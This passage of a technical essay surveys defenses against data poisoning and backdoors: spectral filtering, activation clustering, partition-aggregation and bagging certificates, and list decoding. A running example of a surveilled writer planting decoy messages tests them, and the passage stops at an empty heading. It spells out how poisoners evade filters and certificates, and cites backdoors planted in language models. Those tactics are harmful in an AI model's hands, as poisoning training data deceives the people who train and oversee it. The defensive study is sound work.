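The spectral method can also fail when there is too little poison. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) planted a one-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 and varied the number of poisoned images. The attack succeeded 63% of the time with 125 poisoned images, but the spectral method removed the backdoor completely only once there were about 512. With 64 to 256, it removed clean images instead, and the attack succeeded more often on the retrained model than on an undefended one.

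Clean images may vary more in some unrelated direction than the poison does in its own direction. SPECTRE corrects for this in four steps.

1. Compress the representations of the class to a smaller number of dimensions.
2. Estimate the average and the covariance of the clean examples, that is, how much they vary in each direction. The estimators are robust, meaning that a minority of bad examples can't distort them much.
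3. Rescale the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. This is called whitening, and it makes any direction in which the poison adds variance stand out.
4. Score each example by a mixture of its overall distance from the centre and its distance along the directions that stand out, then remove the top 1.5ε as before.

The mixture helps because an attacker can evade a score that uses only one direction. One such attack splits the poisoned images into groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and uses all the pixels together once the model is in use. With 250 poisons in two groups, SPECTRE left 30 in the data, while a score based only on the top direction after whitening left 97. With 62 poisons in three groups, both left 5.

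For these comparisons, Hayase and colleagues report poisoned images numbering from 1.24% to 10% of the clean images in the class. They tested the one-pixel trigger with up to 1,024 poisoned images, which is 17% of the class after those images are added, and SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every size.

This design doesn't help when the poison is the majority, because no robust estimator can tolerate corruption in more than half of its data. In the target's class, the estimator would learn the average and covariance of the decoys. Whitening would then make the decoys look ordinary and push the 200 honest messages further out, so a better estimate of the decoys would make the filter more certain to delete the honest messages. The collector would also have only 2,000 messages in the target's class. Hayase and colleagues found that 5,000 images per class were too few for a robust estimate of CIFAR-10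 representations, which have 4,096 dimensions. With 2,000 messages, even 60 dimensions could be too many.

SPECTRE has also had mixed results against poison that makes up a minority of a class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on distilled datasets, in which a few synthetic images stand in for a large training set. SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned images well on a dataset of house numbers, but its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10. The tests ran it only on the class that contained the poison, which made detection easier.

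### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) builds on the idea that a backdoored network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. It labels a clean picture of a speed-limit sign correctly because of how the sign looks, but it gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of the sticker. The network's last hidden layer should therefore respond differently to the two pictures.

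Chen and colleagues' method trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the responses of its last hidden layer for each class, and compresses them to a few dimensions. It then splits each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle. Chen and colleagues report that in their experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, this put poisoned and legitimate examples into different clusters more than 99% of the time. To poison the reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive ones and labelled them negative.

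K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the class, so the defender needs a way to decide whether one of them is poison, and which. Chen and colleagues propose three methods for doing this.

The first test compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, so a cluster is suspect if its share of the class is smaller than the largest share the defender thinks an adversary could have poisoned. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. If the score is high, the smaller cluster is the poison, "assuming that the adversary cannot poison more than half of the data". The third retrains the network without a suspect cluster, then uses it to classify that cluster's examples. If most of them get their original label, the cluster is legitimate, and if most are assigned to some other class, it is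 poison.

In the target's class, k-means would ideally produce one cluster of 1,800 decoys and one of 200 honest messages. Both size-based rules would then flag the honest messages. A toolkit's documentation page, *training filtering*, lists another rule, which treats clusters far from the centre of their own class as poisoned. This rule would also flag the honest messages, because the centre is among the decoys.

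The retraining test doesn't depend on cluster size, but it can fail when the target writes its own decoys. It works well when poison comes from another class and carries the wrong label, because the retrained model can assign the poison to its original class. The target's decoys have no other original class. Suppose the collector removes the 200 honest messages and trains on the decoys and the ordinary class. If the honest messages don't resemble the decoys, the new model will probably classify them as ordinary, and the test will flag them as poison. If the collector removes the decoys instead, the model learns about the target from only 200 messages and probably classifies the decoys as ordinary too, so the test flags both clusters. If the target has habits of spelling or phrasing in everything it writes, the model may classify both clusters as the target's, and the test will flag neither.

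Chen and colleagues also suggest that a person look at a summary of each cluster before deleting anything. For images, the summary is an average image or a mosaic, and a mosaic of stop signs with stickers on them is easy to recognise in the speed-limit class. Summaries of the target's messages would show two sets of topics, and a reader would need to know something about the target to tell which set was genuine.

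Clustering can also fail to separate poisoned images from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that their representations don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10.

### Recent uses

Both methods remain in use, and spectral signatures have become a standard defense for models that work with computer code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the method on models that summarize a program in one sentence. The attack taught the model to produce the same false summary whenever a trigger appeared in the code. These models have no classes, so the poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% are shares of the whole training set. Without a defense, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at 1%.

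The usual settings, which measure outliers along ten directions, were suboptimal in six of nine combinations of trigger and poison rate. For one type of trigger at a 5% poison rate, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the defense ran with the usual settings, and the best settings cut that to about 4%. At a 10% poison rate, attacks with the same type of trigger succeeded 99% of the time even with the best settings. Low poison rates needed more directions than high ones, and no single setting worked for every combination.

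Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining the model after each attempt and measuring how often the trigger still worked. A defender facing a real attack can't do this because it doesn't know the trigger. They also tested measures that take less computation. Earlier studies chose settings by the share of the poison that a filter catches, but this poorly predicted whether the attack would survive. The share of the remaining data that is clean predicted it much better. In the target's class that share starts at 10%, and a filter that assumes a 5% poisoning rate and removes 150 clean messages lowers it to under 3%.

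*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to federated learning, running them on each participating device. For every class, the device flags the examples with unusually high spectral scores and those in the smaller of two clusters. It then trains a small generator to imitate the flagged examples and sends it to the server. After training ends, the server uses the combined generators to produce images resembling the flagged examples, and trains the shared model to give every label equal probability on those images. Attack success fell from about 98% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and from 99% to under 4% on a traffic-sign dataset.

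Wehbi and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the devices are malicious, but this doesn't limit how much of a class can be poisoned on a malicious device. Each malicious device poisons 30% of its data, and when the attack uses a single false label, all of that poison lands in one class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if a device's data is evenly spread, about 10% of its images honestly belong to that class, and poison makes up roughly three quarters of the class. The same calculation gives about 93% for the traffic-sign set, which has 43 classes. The experiment spread the data unevenly, so the true figures differ from device to device.

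In this experiment, poison probably made up well over half of the data each filter examined, so the smaller cluster on those devices would be the honest images. The low final attack success doesn't show that the filters worked, because it was measured on the repaired model, and the results don't include how much of the flagged data was poison. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed below 10% in every condition when either filter was switched off. Much of the repair may come from the last stage, in which the server also trains the model on 500 clean, correctly labelled images. The collector has no such images for the target's class.

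## Partition aggregation and other certified defenses

Certified defenses organise training so that a small number of bad examples can't change a prediction, whereas filters search for the poison. Each prediction comes with a certificate, which is a proof that it would stay the same if somebody added or removed up to a stated number of training examples. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates instead put an upper bound on a model's average error.

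### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many classifiers on separate pieces of the data and let them vote.

1. Choose the number of partitions, k.
2. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any piece of data into a number, to each training example and its label. The remainder after dividing that number by k decides which partition the example joins. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
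3. Train k classifiers, each on one partition and nothing else.
4. Give a new input to all k classifiers and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

An extra training example joins one partition and leaves the others unchanged, so it can change at most one vote. This requires the hash to depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead assigned examples to partitions in rotation, inserting one near the start would move every later example to a different partition and might change every classifier. Training on the same partition must also give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each partition and fix the random seed.

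One changed vote can shrink the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. The theorem follows from this. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and n₂ the number for a rival. That rival can't take over as long as the number of added and removed examples is at most

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With more than two labels, the certificate is the smallest r over all the rivals. Altering an example counts as two changes, since it removes the old version and adds a new one.

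### A vote of 700 to 300

Suppose the collector splits the 100,000 messages into 1,000 partitions and a new message gets 700 votes for one label and 300 for the other. The certificate is 200, or 199 if the runner-up would win a tie. If the hash scatters the 1,800 decoys at random, the expected number of partitions with at least one decoy is

1,000 × (1 − 0.999^1,800) ≈ 835.

So the decoys could have influenced about 835 votes, and the certificate covers 200 changes. The theorem still holds but doesn't apply to a change this large. A target that knew the hash function could reach all 1,000 partitions by changing individual words in the decoys until each partition had one.

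Of the other 165 partitions, about 135 contain no message from the target, so their classifiers were never trained on its label. Only about 30 of the 1,000 classifiers learned about the target from honest messages alone.

The classifiers also train on data that the target has already poisoned, so the certificate covers only datasets that differ from the poisoned one by a limited number of messages. If the collector knew that the target had planted no more than 200 messages, it could conclude that the clean data would have produced the same answer. It doesn't know that, and even the answer from clean data could be wrong. If the new message comes from the target and the 700 votes are for "ordinary", the collector misses the message and the certificate applies to that wrong answer.

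This problem does not show up in published results. Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, which counts a test image only if the vote is both stable and correct. They can check correctness because they have clean test images with reliable labels. The collector has no clean test messages from the target and so cannot make the same check.

Using more partitions would not let the collector certify the target's label against 1,800 decoys. A certificate can't exceed k/2, so covering that many decoys would take at least 3,600 partitions. But a classifier trained without any examples of a label will almost never vote for it, and the target's 2,000 messages can reach at most 2,000 partitions. The target's label can therefore get at most 2,000 votes however large k is, so its certificate can't exceed 1,000.

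A certificate in favour of any class covers at most half as many changes as the class has examples, so it can't cover all the poison in that class when ε is above one half. Levine and Feizi don't assume a clean majority anywhere, but their method can't certify a prediction of the target's label unless most of the examples with that label are clean.

Predictions of "ordinary" have no such ceiling. With 4,000 partitions, each classifier trains on about 25 messages, with an average of half a message from the target. Most classifiers would then label everything ordinary, and a unanimous vote would have a certificate of about 2,000, which is enough to cover the decoys. The collector could be certain that the decoys did not change the prediction, but only because the ensemble would label nearly every message ordinary.

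### Published certificates beside class sizes

The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still certifiably correct. Levine and Feizi's best medians give quite a different impression when compared with the number of examples in a class. The last column of the table is for an adversary that puts all its planted examples into a single class.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy without attack | Median certificate | Examples per class | Planted share of the class |
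|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70% | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89% | 20 | about 900 | 2% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3,000 | 93% | 509 | about 6,000 | 8% |

MNIST does best because digits are easy to learn. With 3,000 partitions, each classifier trains on about 20 images, or two per digit, and is right only half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 needs larger partitions. With 50 partitions, single classifiers are right 56% of the time and the vote 70%. With 250, those figures fall to 35% and 56%, and the median certificate drops from 9 to 5. With 1,000, the vote is right on fewer than half of the test images, so there is no median certificate.

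In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) propose a rule of thumb for the largest usable number of partitions, which is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples a learner needs to do the task. Their tests on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes support the estimate. Those tests used at most 16 partitions, so no certificate could cover more than 8 poisoned examples.

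Wang and Feizi made each classifier narrower as the number of classifiers grew, and training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Classification was slower, taking about two minutes for 50,000 images instead of 15 seconds.

For the collector, the 100,000 messages in the whole set are the wrong figure to put into this rule, because only 2,000 of them carry the target's label. If a classifier needed 100 messages from the target to learn anything useful, the collector could afford 20 partitions, and no certificate would exceed 10. (The figure of 100 is only for illustration, and for a writer with unremarkable habits it may well be too low.)

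Levine and Feizi also prove much larger certificates against an attacker who can change only labels. Each classifier trains on every image without its label, plus the labels in its own partition. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate rises to 392 changed labels. On MNIST-1-7, the ensemble classifies 95.5% of the test set correctly, and all of those images stay correctly classified after 5,952 of the 13,007 labels are changed. But the target misleads through content rather than labels, so these certificates don't apply to its class.

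### Finite Aggregation

Partition aggregation assumes that every planted example moves a vote from the winning class to the runner-up. Some can't, because the vote they affect was already going to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses this fact to improve the certified defense.

Finite aggregation splits the data into k × d small partitions, copies each one into d of k × d training sets, and trains a classifier on every set. As in partition aggregation, each classifier trains on about 1/k of the data, and each example reaches 1/k of the classifiers. If a share a of the d classifiers that use a given partition vote for the winner and a share b for the runner-up, then poisoning that partition can shrink the winner's lead, as a fraction of all votes, by at most (1 + a − b)/k. Partition aggregation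 always uses the worst case, 2/k. To compute the certificate, the defender adds up finite aggregation's per-partition bounds from largest to smallest and counts how many fit within the lead.

With k = 1,000 and a vote of 70% to 30%, the lead is 0.4, and poisoning one partition can reduce it by 1.4/1,000 on average. The certificate therefore can't exceed 285, and it gets that high only if the classifiers trained on each partition split their votes in about the same proportion. That is a decent improvement on 200 but far below 1,800.

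The gains in Wang and colleagues' tests were smaller. With k = 50 and d = 32, the share of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly and certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gains on MNIST and on traffic signs were about 3 and 5 percentage points. Accuracy without an attack stayed the same, but the method required 1,600 classifiers on CIFAR-10 instead of 50.

Wang and Feizi also mention other voting variants, including Run-off Election, which adds a second round of voting, and Temporal Aggregation, which trains each classifier on data from a different period.

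### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an old method for making classifiers more stable. It draws many random subsamples from the training set, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it also yields certificates. If the adversary only inserts examples, the certificate is

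r = ⌈n × ((1 + g)^(1/m) − 1) − 1⌉,

where n is the size of the training set, m the size of a subsample, g the gap between the winner's and the runner-up's share of the vote, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. (The full formula subtracts two tiny rounding terms from g.) With 100,000 messages, subsamples of 100 and a vote of 70% to 30%, the collector gets a certificate of 337 insertions. If the adversary replaces existing messages instead, it is 222.

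Jia and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight. For any larger number of changes, some learner would produce the same votes, but a suitably poisoned dataset would make its predicted class lose the lead. A larger certificate therefore requires knowledge of how the particular learner behaves. On MNIST, with 1,000 classifiers trained on 100 images each, 91.1% of test images were classified correctly and certified against 100 poisoned examples.

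The defender can train models on only some of the possible subsamples, so it has to estimate the vote shares, and the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty. Wang and colleagues point out that these small chances of error add up for a service that keeps classifying new inputs. They also found that bagging does somewhat worse than partition aggregation in practice. On CIFAR-10 with ten poisoned examples, bagging certifies fewer than 40% of test images, while partition aggregation certifies more than 46%.

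According to Jia and colleagues, the protection works because most subsamples contain no poisoned examples when such examples are a minority of the training set. This requires the subsamples to be small enough. The decoys are only 1.8% of the collector's messages, but about 84% of subsamples of 100 messages would contain at least one. The collector would have to shrink the subsamples to 38 messages for slightly more than half of them to contain no decoys. About 93% of those decoy-free subsamples would also contain no honest message from the target, so the classifiers trained on them would learn nothing about the target.

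Certificates for single predictions can also understate the robustness of predictions across a whole test set, because they let the adversary use its entire budget on each test example separately. If a budget is big enough to flip either of two predictions but not both, neither gets a certificate, even though at least one will stay the same. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute how many predictions a single attack could change at once. They also replace bagging's random subsampling with a hash to limit how many classifiers each poisoned example can reach. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a single changed example, the results of certifying predictions separately and collectively always differed by less than one percentage point.

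### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All of these certificates are far below 1,800, and Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggest in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no method could do much better. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs at least n clean examples to get a particular input right, no defense with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones and still get that input right. This limit is up to a constant factor that the conjecture doesn't specify. The conjecture assumes an adversary who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove examples.

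Intuitively, if learning takes n examples and one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n will contain one poisoned example on average. A more careful argument compares two possible worlds, U and V, in which the correct answer for the same input differs. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Telling U from V with reasonable confidence takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples. An adversary can make N examples from U look exactly like N examples from V by changing δN of them on average. So the harder the two worlds are to tell apart, the more data a learner needs and the fewer examples an adversary has to change.

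Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In the easiest, each label has exactly one kind of input. In the hardest, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. In the third, each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points. The proofs exclude learners that ignore the training labels, since one that always gives the same answer can be right by luck and no poison can affect it. The conjecture is still unproven for real datasets.

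If the lethal dose conjecture is true, partition aggregation is close to the best possible defense, provided that its classifiers learn efficiently. The defender divides N training examples into about N/n partitions, where n is just enough examples to learn from. Wang and colleagues tested this approach by training on more varied versions of the images, so that the classifiers learned more from each one. At similar accuracy, the vote could tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs. This is good evidence that better learners make better defenses. It doesn't test the conjectured upper limit on how many poisoned examples any defense can tolerate, which the collector would want to know.

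Taken at face value and without its unknown constant, the formula implies that tolerating 1,800 poisoned messages out of 100,000 would require a learner that needs at most 55 messages. On average, about one of those 55 would be from the target. I would not expect any learner to recognise a writer from about one message, decoy or not.

The target would have to be recognisable from a single message, and nine times out of ten that message would be a decoy.

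Under the conjecture, the number of poisoned examples a defense can tolerate can grow with the dataset, but ordinary training doesn't achieve that growth. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 documents compromised language models of every size tested, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

### Hashing by source

An obvious fix is to hash the source of a message instead of its text. The hash may use anything in the example, and the collector can store the source there. All messages from one source then land in the same partition, so a source affects at most one vote however much it writes, and a certificate of 200 covers 200 dishonest sources instead of 200 dishonest messages.

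Partitioning by source works well for the ordinary class. If the target posts 500 messages from an account nobody has linked to it, it can influence only one classifier instead of several hundred. But the collector has to count sources as strictly as in the audit, because hashing by account would let a target with ten accounts influence up to ten classifiers.

The target's class, however, has only one source, so all 2,000 messages go into one partition and the other 999 classifiers are trained without the target's label. Any new message gets at most one vote for the target and at least 999 for "ordinary". The ensemble is right about 98% of the time on messages like those in the training set, and its predictions have certificates of at least 499 sources, but it labels everything the target sends "ordinary".

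Using fewer partitions doesn't solve the problem. With two, the classifier trained on the target's messages could at best produce a tie. If the collector broke ties in favor of the target's label, the outcome would depend on that one classifier, and the certificate would be zero. The label can win outright only if more than half of the partitions contain messages from the target that reached the collector through separate sources.

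A collector could instead copy all 2,000 messages into every partition and hash only the ordinary messages by source. The theorem then holds for changes to the ordinary class, where a clean majority is plausible. It does not protect against the decoys, because every classifier trains on all of them.

### Certificates from 2026

Two newer methods work out the effect of poison in more detail, and each assumes a particular budget for the adversary. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calculates the worst attack exactly instead of bounding its effect with a vote. The method expresses the adversary's changes, every step of training and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as one that is 1 if the adversary changed a given training example and 0 if it didn't.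 A solver searches for the changes that do the most damage, and if it finishes, it returns the worst possible attack and a proof that nothing worse exists.

The budget is the maximum number of examples the adversary can change. Depending on the version, the adversary may alter each one by a limited amount or replace it with anything, but it can't add examples. The result also holds for only one random starting point and one order of the training data.

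The calculation requires a great deal of computing power. Sosnin and colleagues used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On 100 synthetic points, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only when the adversary could flip fewer than six labels. With six or more, it gave valid but looser limits. Older methods that approximate each training step gave no guarantees on these problems.

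Even a much faster solver would not help with the target's class. With a budget of 1,800 messages, the adversary can replace nine tenths of the class, for instance with copies of ordinary messages, so an exact calculation would presumably confirm that the worst case is very bad.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, extend bagging to backdoors. The adversary's budget has four parts: how many training examples it may corrupt, how far it may move the content of each, how far it may change each label, and how far it may alter the test input, where a trigger would appear. The defender trains thousands of classifiers on random subsamples, with random noise added to the content and sometimes to the labels, then adds noise to the test input and takes a vote. Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, which measure how different two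 probability distributions are, to bound how far corruption within the budget can shift the distribution of the noisy training sets, and hence the vote.

On MNIST-1-7, a defense that uses subsampling certified more than 45% of test images against a backdoor attack that corrupted 2% of the training set, with small changes to each image. An earlier method that added noise without subsampling gave no useful certificates when more than 0.5% of the training set was corrupted. If all the corrupted images in the 2% attack were in one of the two classes, they would make up about 4% of that class.

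Much of the benefit over plain bagging comes from limiting how far each example can move. When Rose and Oprea doubled that limit on the full MNIST set, from 1 to 2 in their units, the certificate was almost the same as with no limit. The decoys aren't altered versions of honest messages, so a collector would have no basis for setting such a limit and would be left with roughly the bagging certificate for replaced messages, which was 222 in the running example.

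## What the class's own data cannot reveal

A better filter or voting method might help the target's class somewhat more. But some questions about the target can't be answered from that class's messages, however many the collector has and whatever it does with them.

### Two worlds, one training set

Suppose all 2,000 messages in the target's class contain the phrase "as we discussed", and no messages in the ordinary class do. This could happen in two ways.

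- In world A, the phrase is a habit. The target puts it in every message it sends, on any channel. All 2,000 messages are honest, so ε = 0.
- In world B, the target knows about the tap. It puts the phrase in every message that it expects the collector to read and leaves it out of all the others. All 2,000 messages are poisoned, so ε = 1.

The 2,000 messages and the 98,000 ordinary ones are identical in both worlds. A new message then arrives with the target's spelling and punctuation but without the phrase. In world A the target always includes the phrase, so somebody else wrote the message, perhaps a colleague with similar habits. In world B the target wrote it.

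A training procedure depends only on the training set, which is the same in both worlds, so it returns the same classifier in both. Labeling the new message "target" is a false alarm in world A, and labeling it "ordinary" misses the target in world B. Randomizing the procedure doesn't help. If it answers "target" with probability p, it is wrong with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, and in the worse of the two worlds the procedure does no better than a coin toss.

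This holds for any method, whether a neural network, a filter or a thousand voting classifiers. More data of the same kind would not help, because two million messages from the tapped channel would also be identical in both worlds.

One might object that world B is far-fetched, since most people don't manage their phrasing for the benefit of eavesdroppers. That may be right, but the collector can't have learned it from the messages. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B after reading the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by

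P(data | A) / P(data | B),

and this ratio is 1. A collector who thought world A ten times as likely before reading the 2,000 messages should think exactly the same afterwards. The ten-to-one belief is outside information, and it is only as good as its source.

The collector could also train a classifier that ignores the phrase. This works in world B and causes some false alarms in world A, but the collector has to know which phrase to ignore. The same pair of worlds can be constructed for the target's spelling, punctuation, favourite subjects and anything else it can control, and a classifier that ignored all of these would have no features left to use.

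### A classifier that never changes

A short proof shows that if the adversary may have written the whole class, no training procedure that learns from the class can guarantee the same result whatever the adversary writes.

Let A(T, O) be the classifier that a procedure returns from a target's class T and an ordinary class O. Full robustness means that A(T, O) = A(T′, O) for any two versions T and T′ of the target's class. One possible version, T₀, is 2,000 copies of the word "hello", so A(T, O) = A(T₀, O) for every T. The classifier therefore depends only on O and is the same for every target.

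Requiring less robustness doesn't easily get around this. Even if the procedure only had to ignore the replacement of any single message, but for every possible class, it would still have to produce the same classifier for T and T′, because 2,000 single-message replacements turn one into the other. Useful certificates therefore apply to one prediction on one dataset, and eventually stop holding as the data change.

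They also compete with each other. Suppose the procedure gives a message to the target when it trains on T and calls the same message ordinary when it trains on T′. Let the certificates for these two predictions cover r and r′ replaced messages. Then

r + r′ < 2,000,

because otherwise some class would lie within r replacements of T and within r′ of T′, and the procedure would have to give both answers on it. If the first prediction withstands 1,800 replacements, the second withstands at most 199. The limit holds for every training procedure, whether or not it uses votes.

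### When the backdoor is just a feature

The phrase is the same feature of the same messages in worlds A and B, and only the target's intentions differ. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues similarly about backdoors in general that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

They support this with examples rather than a theorem. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the correct labels in place. Models trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture, so a detector would have no obvious reason to flag it. In another example, nobody tampers with the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and an attacker can get that label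 by adding a small tennis ball to some other picture. In CIFAR-10, antlers push a model towards "deer" in the same way.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that each existing type of defense depends on an assumption. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples are separated in the model's representations. Partition aggregation assumes that features shared by many examples are enough for accurate predictions. Another defense assumes that poisoned examples don't improve a model's performance on clean ones, which clean-label attacks can violate.

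Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and they define strength precisely. A feature φ is a function that gives 1 for inputs that have some property and 0 for the rest. Train many models on random subsets of the data, and let g_φ(k) be their average score on unseen examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. The strength of φ at k is

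s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k),

or how much one more such example helps. Let the trigger φ* appear in p training examples, and let each model train on a fraction q of the data. The assumption is that for some δ > 0,

s_φ*(qp) ≥ δ + s_φ(qp)

for every other feature φ that also appears in p examples.

The reasoning is that a working backdoor takes models from failing to succeeding on triggered inputs as k rises from 0 to p, so its strength must be large at some k in that range. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor.

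To use the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training image helped the models classify each other image. They then looked for the group of images that helped its own members most, compared with the rest of the data. They prove that if δ is large enough to outweigh the errors in these estimates, the best group of size p is exactly the poisoned set. Finding the best group takes too long, so they used an approximate search and removed the images that came up most often. In one test with mislabelled poison in 1.5% of the images, the undefended model was right on 20% of images with the trigger. Spectral signatures raised this to 31%, and the new method to 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 87% to 85%.

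The assumption fails if the whole class carries the feature. A feature's strength depends only on which examples have it, so if all 2,000 messages contain "as we discussed", any other trait found in exactly those messages is equally strong, including the target's genuine spelling habits. The gap in strength is then zero, but the assumption requires a positive gap δ, so the proof doesn't apply. If the search found anything, it would find the whole class, and removing that would leave the collector with no messages from the target.

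With 1,800 decoys and 200 honest messages there need not be a tie, but after a model has seen several hundred messages with a phrase, one more probably changes it very little. Khaddaj and colleagues ran into this in one of their eight settings, with 5% mislabelled poison. The trigger's measured strength was about zero, and it separated poisoned images from clean ones little better than chance. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this. A collector who doesn't know the trigger couldn't check for this problem, and until they found the right subset size, the 200 honest messages might look like the strongest feature, since each extra one still changes the model.

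### A list with one good answer

The situation improves if even a small minority of the messages are honest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* proposes list-decodable learning, in which the learner returns a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. No single answer can be guaranteed accurate because, if half the data are honest, the other half could be a shifted copy of them, and nobody could tell which half was real.

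Poison that resembles the honest data does little harm, and poison that looks very different forms its own group, which the learner can give a separate entry on the list.

The standard problem is to estimate the average of the honest examples. Suppose that the honest examples have variance at most σ² in every direction, that the learner knows their fraction α, and that there are at least d/α examples with d numbers each. *Learning from Untrusted Data* proves that the learner can then return a number of candidates proportional to 1/α, one of which lies within a constant multiple of

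σ √(log(2/α)/α)

of the true average. This is σ/√α apart from the logarithm. If α is at least 0.51, the list needs only one entry.

For the target's class, α = 0.1 and the formula gives 5.5σ. The 2,000 messages are enough for representations of up to 200 numbers. If the honest messages vary by σ in all 200 directions, a typical one lies about 14σ from their average. The good candidate would then be closer to the average than most honest messages are, provided the unspecified constant is small.

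The target can force the list to have about ten entries by writing its 1,800 decoys as nine sets of 200, each in the consistent style of a different invented person. With the honest messages, that makes ten groups of equal size, any of which could be the real one. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) uses such a mixture to show that no method can always succeed with a much shorter list.

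The list doesn't need to be much longer either. Each candidate has to account for a fraction α of the data, and if the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each one's share belongs to it alone. The list can therefore have at most 2/α candidates, or 20 when α = 0.1.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that an error of about σ/√α is essentially the best possible when only a limit on the variance is known. If the honest data follow a Gaussian distribution with the same known spread in every direction, the best possible error falls to about √log(1/α) times that spread. The table compares the two errors for a class of 2,000 messages, in units of σ and with the unknown constants set to 1.

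| Honest fraction α | Honest messages | Candidates | Error with limited variance | Best error for a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 100 | 23 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1,000 | 87 | 2.6 |

The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that in list-decodable learning the error often has to grow without limit as α, the honest fraction, goes to 0. The list of candidate averages grows too. With a single honest message in the class, the theory allows about 2,000 candidates, which a collector could match by listing every message. With no honest messages, the true average could be anywhere, so the guarantee is empty. List-decodable learning therefore applies to a class with a poisoned majority but not to one with no honest examples. The collector also has to supply α, and its audit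 can't rule out that α is zero.

*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) asks whether a longer list could buy a smaller error. For Gaussian data with a spread of 1 in every direction, the answer is yes. An error of τ is possible with a list of about

exp(log²(1/α)/τ²)

candidates, up to a constant in the exponent, and no method can do it with fewer. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With α = 0.1 and that constant set to 1, an error of 1 takes about 200 candidates and an error of 0.5 about 1.6 billion. For an error of 0.1, the list would have more than 10²²⁹ entries. The paper's algorithm also needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the list, which puts even the list of 200 out of reach for a class of 2,000 messages.

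These results concern averages, but the collector wants a classifier. *Learning from Untrusted Data* has a more general theorem that covers linear classifiers, but the error it allows for them is larger than that of a model that always predicts "fifty-fifty", so the guarantee is essentially vacuous. The collector could instead build a classifier around each candidate average, but choosing one would still require information from outside the list, such as a few trusted examples.

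### The price of a minority

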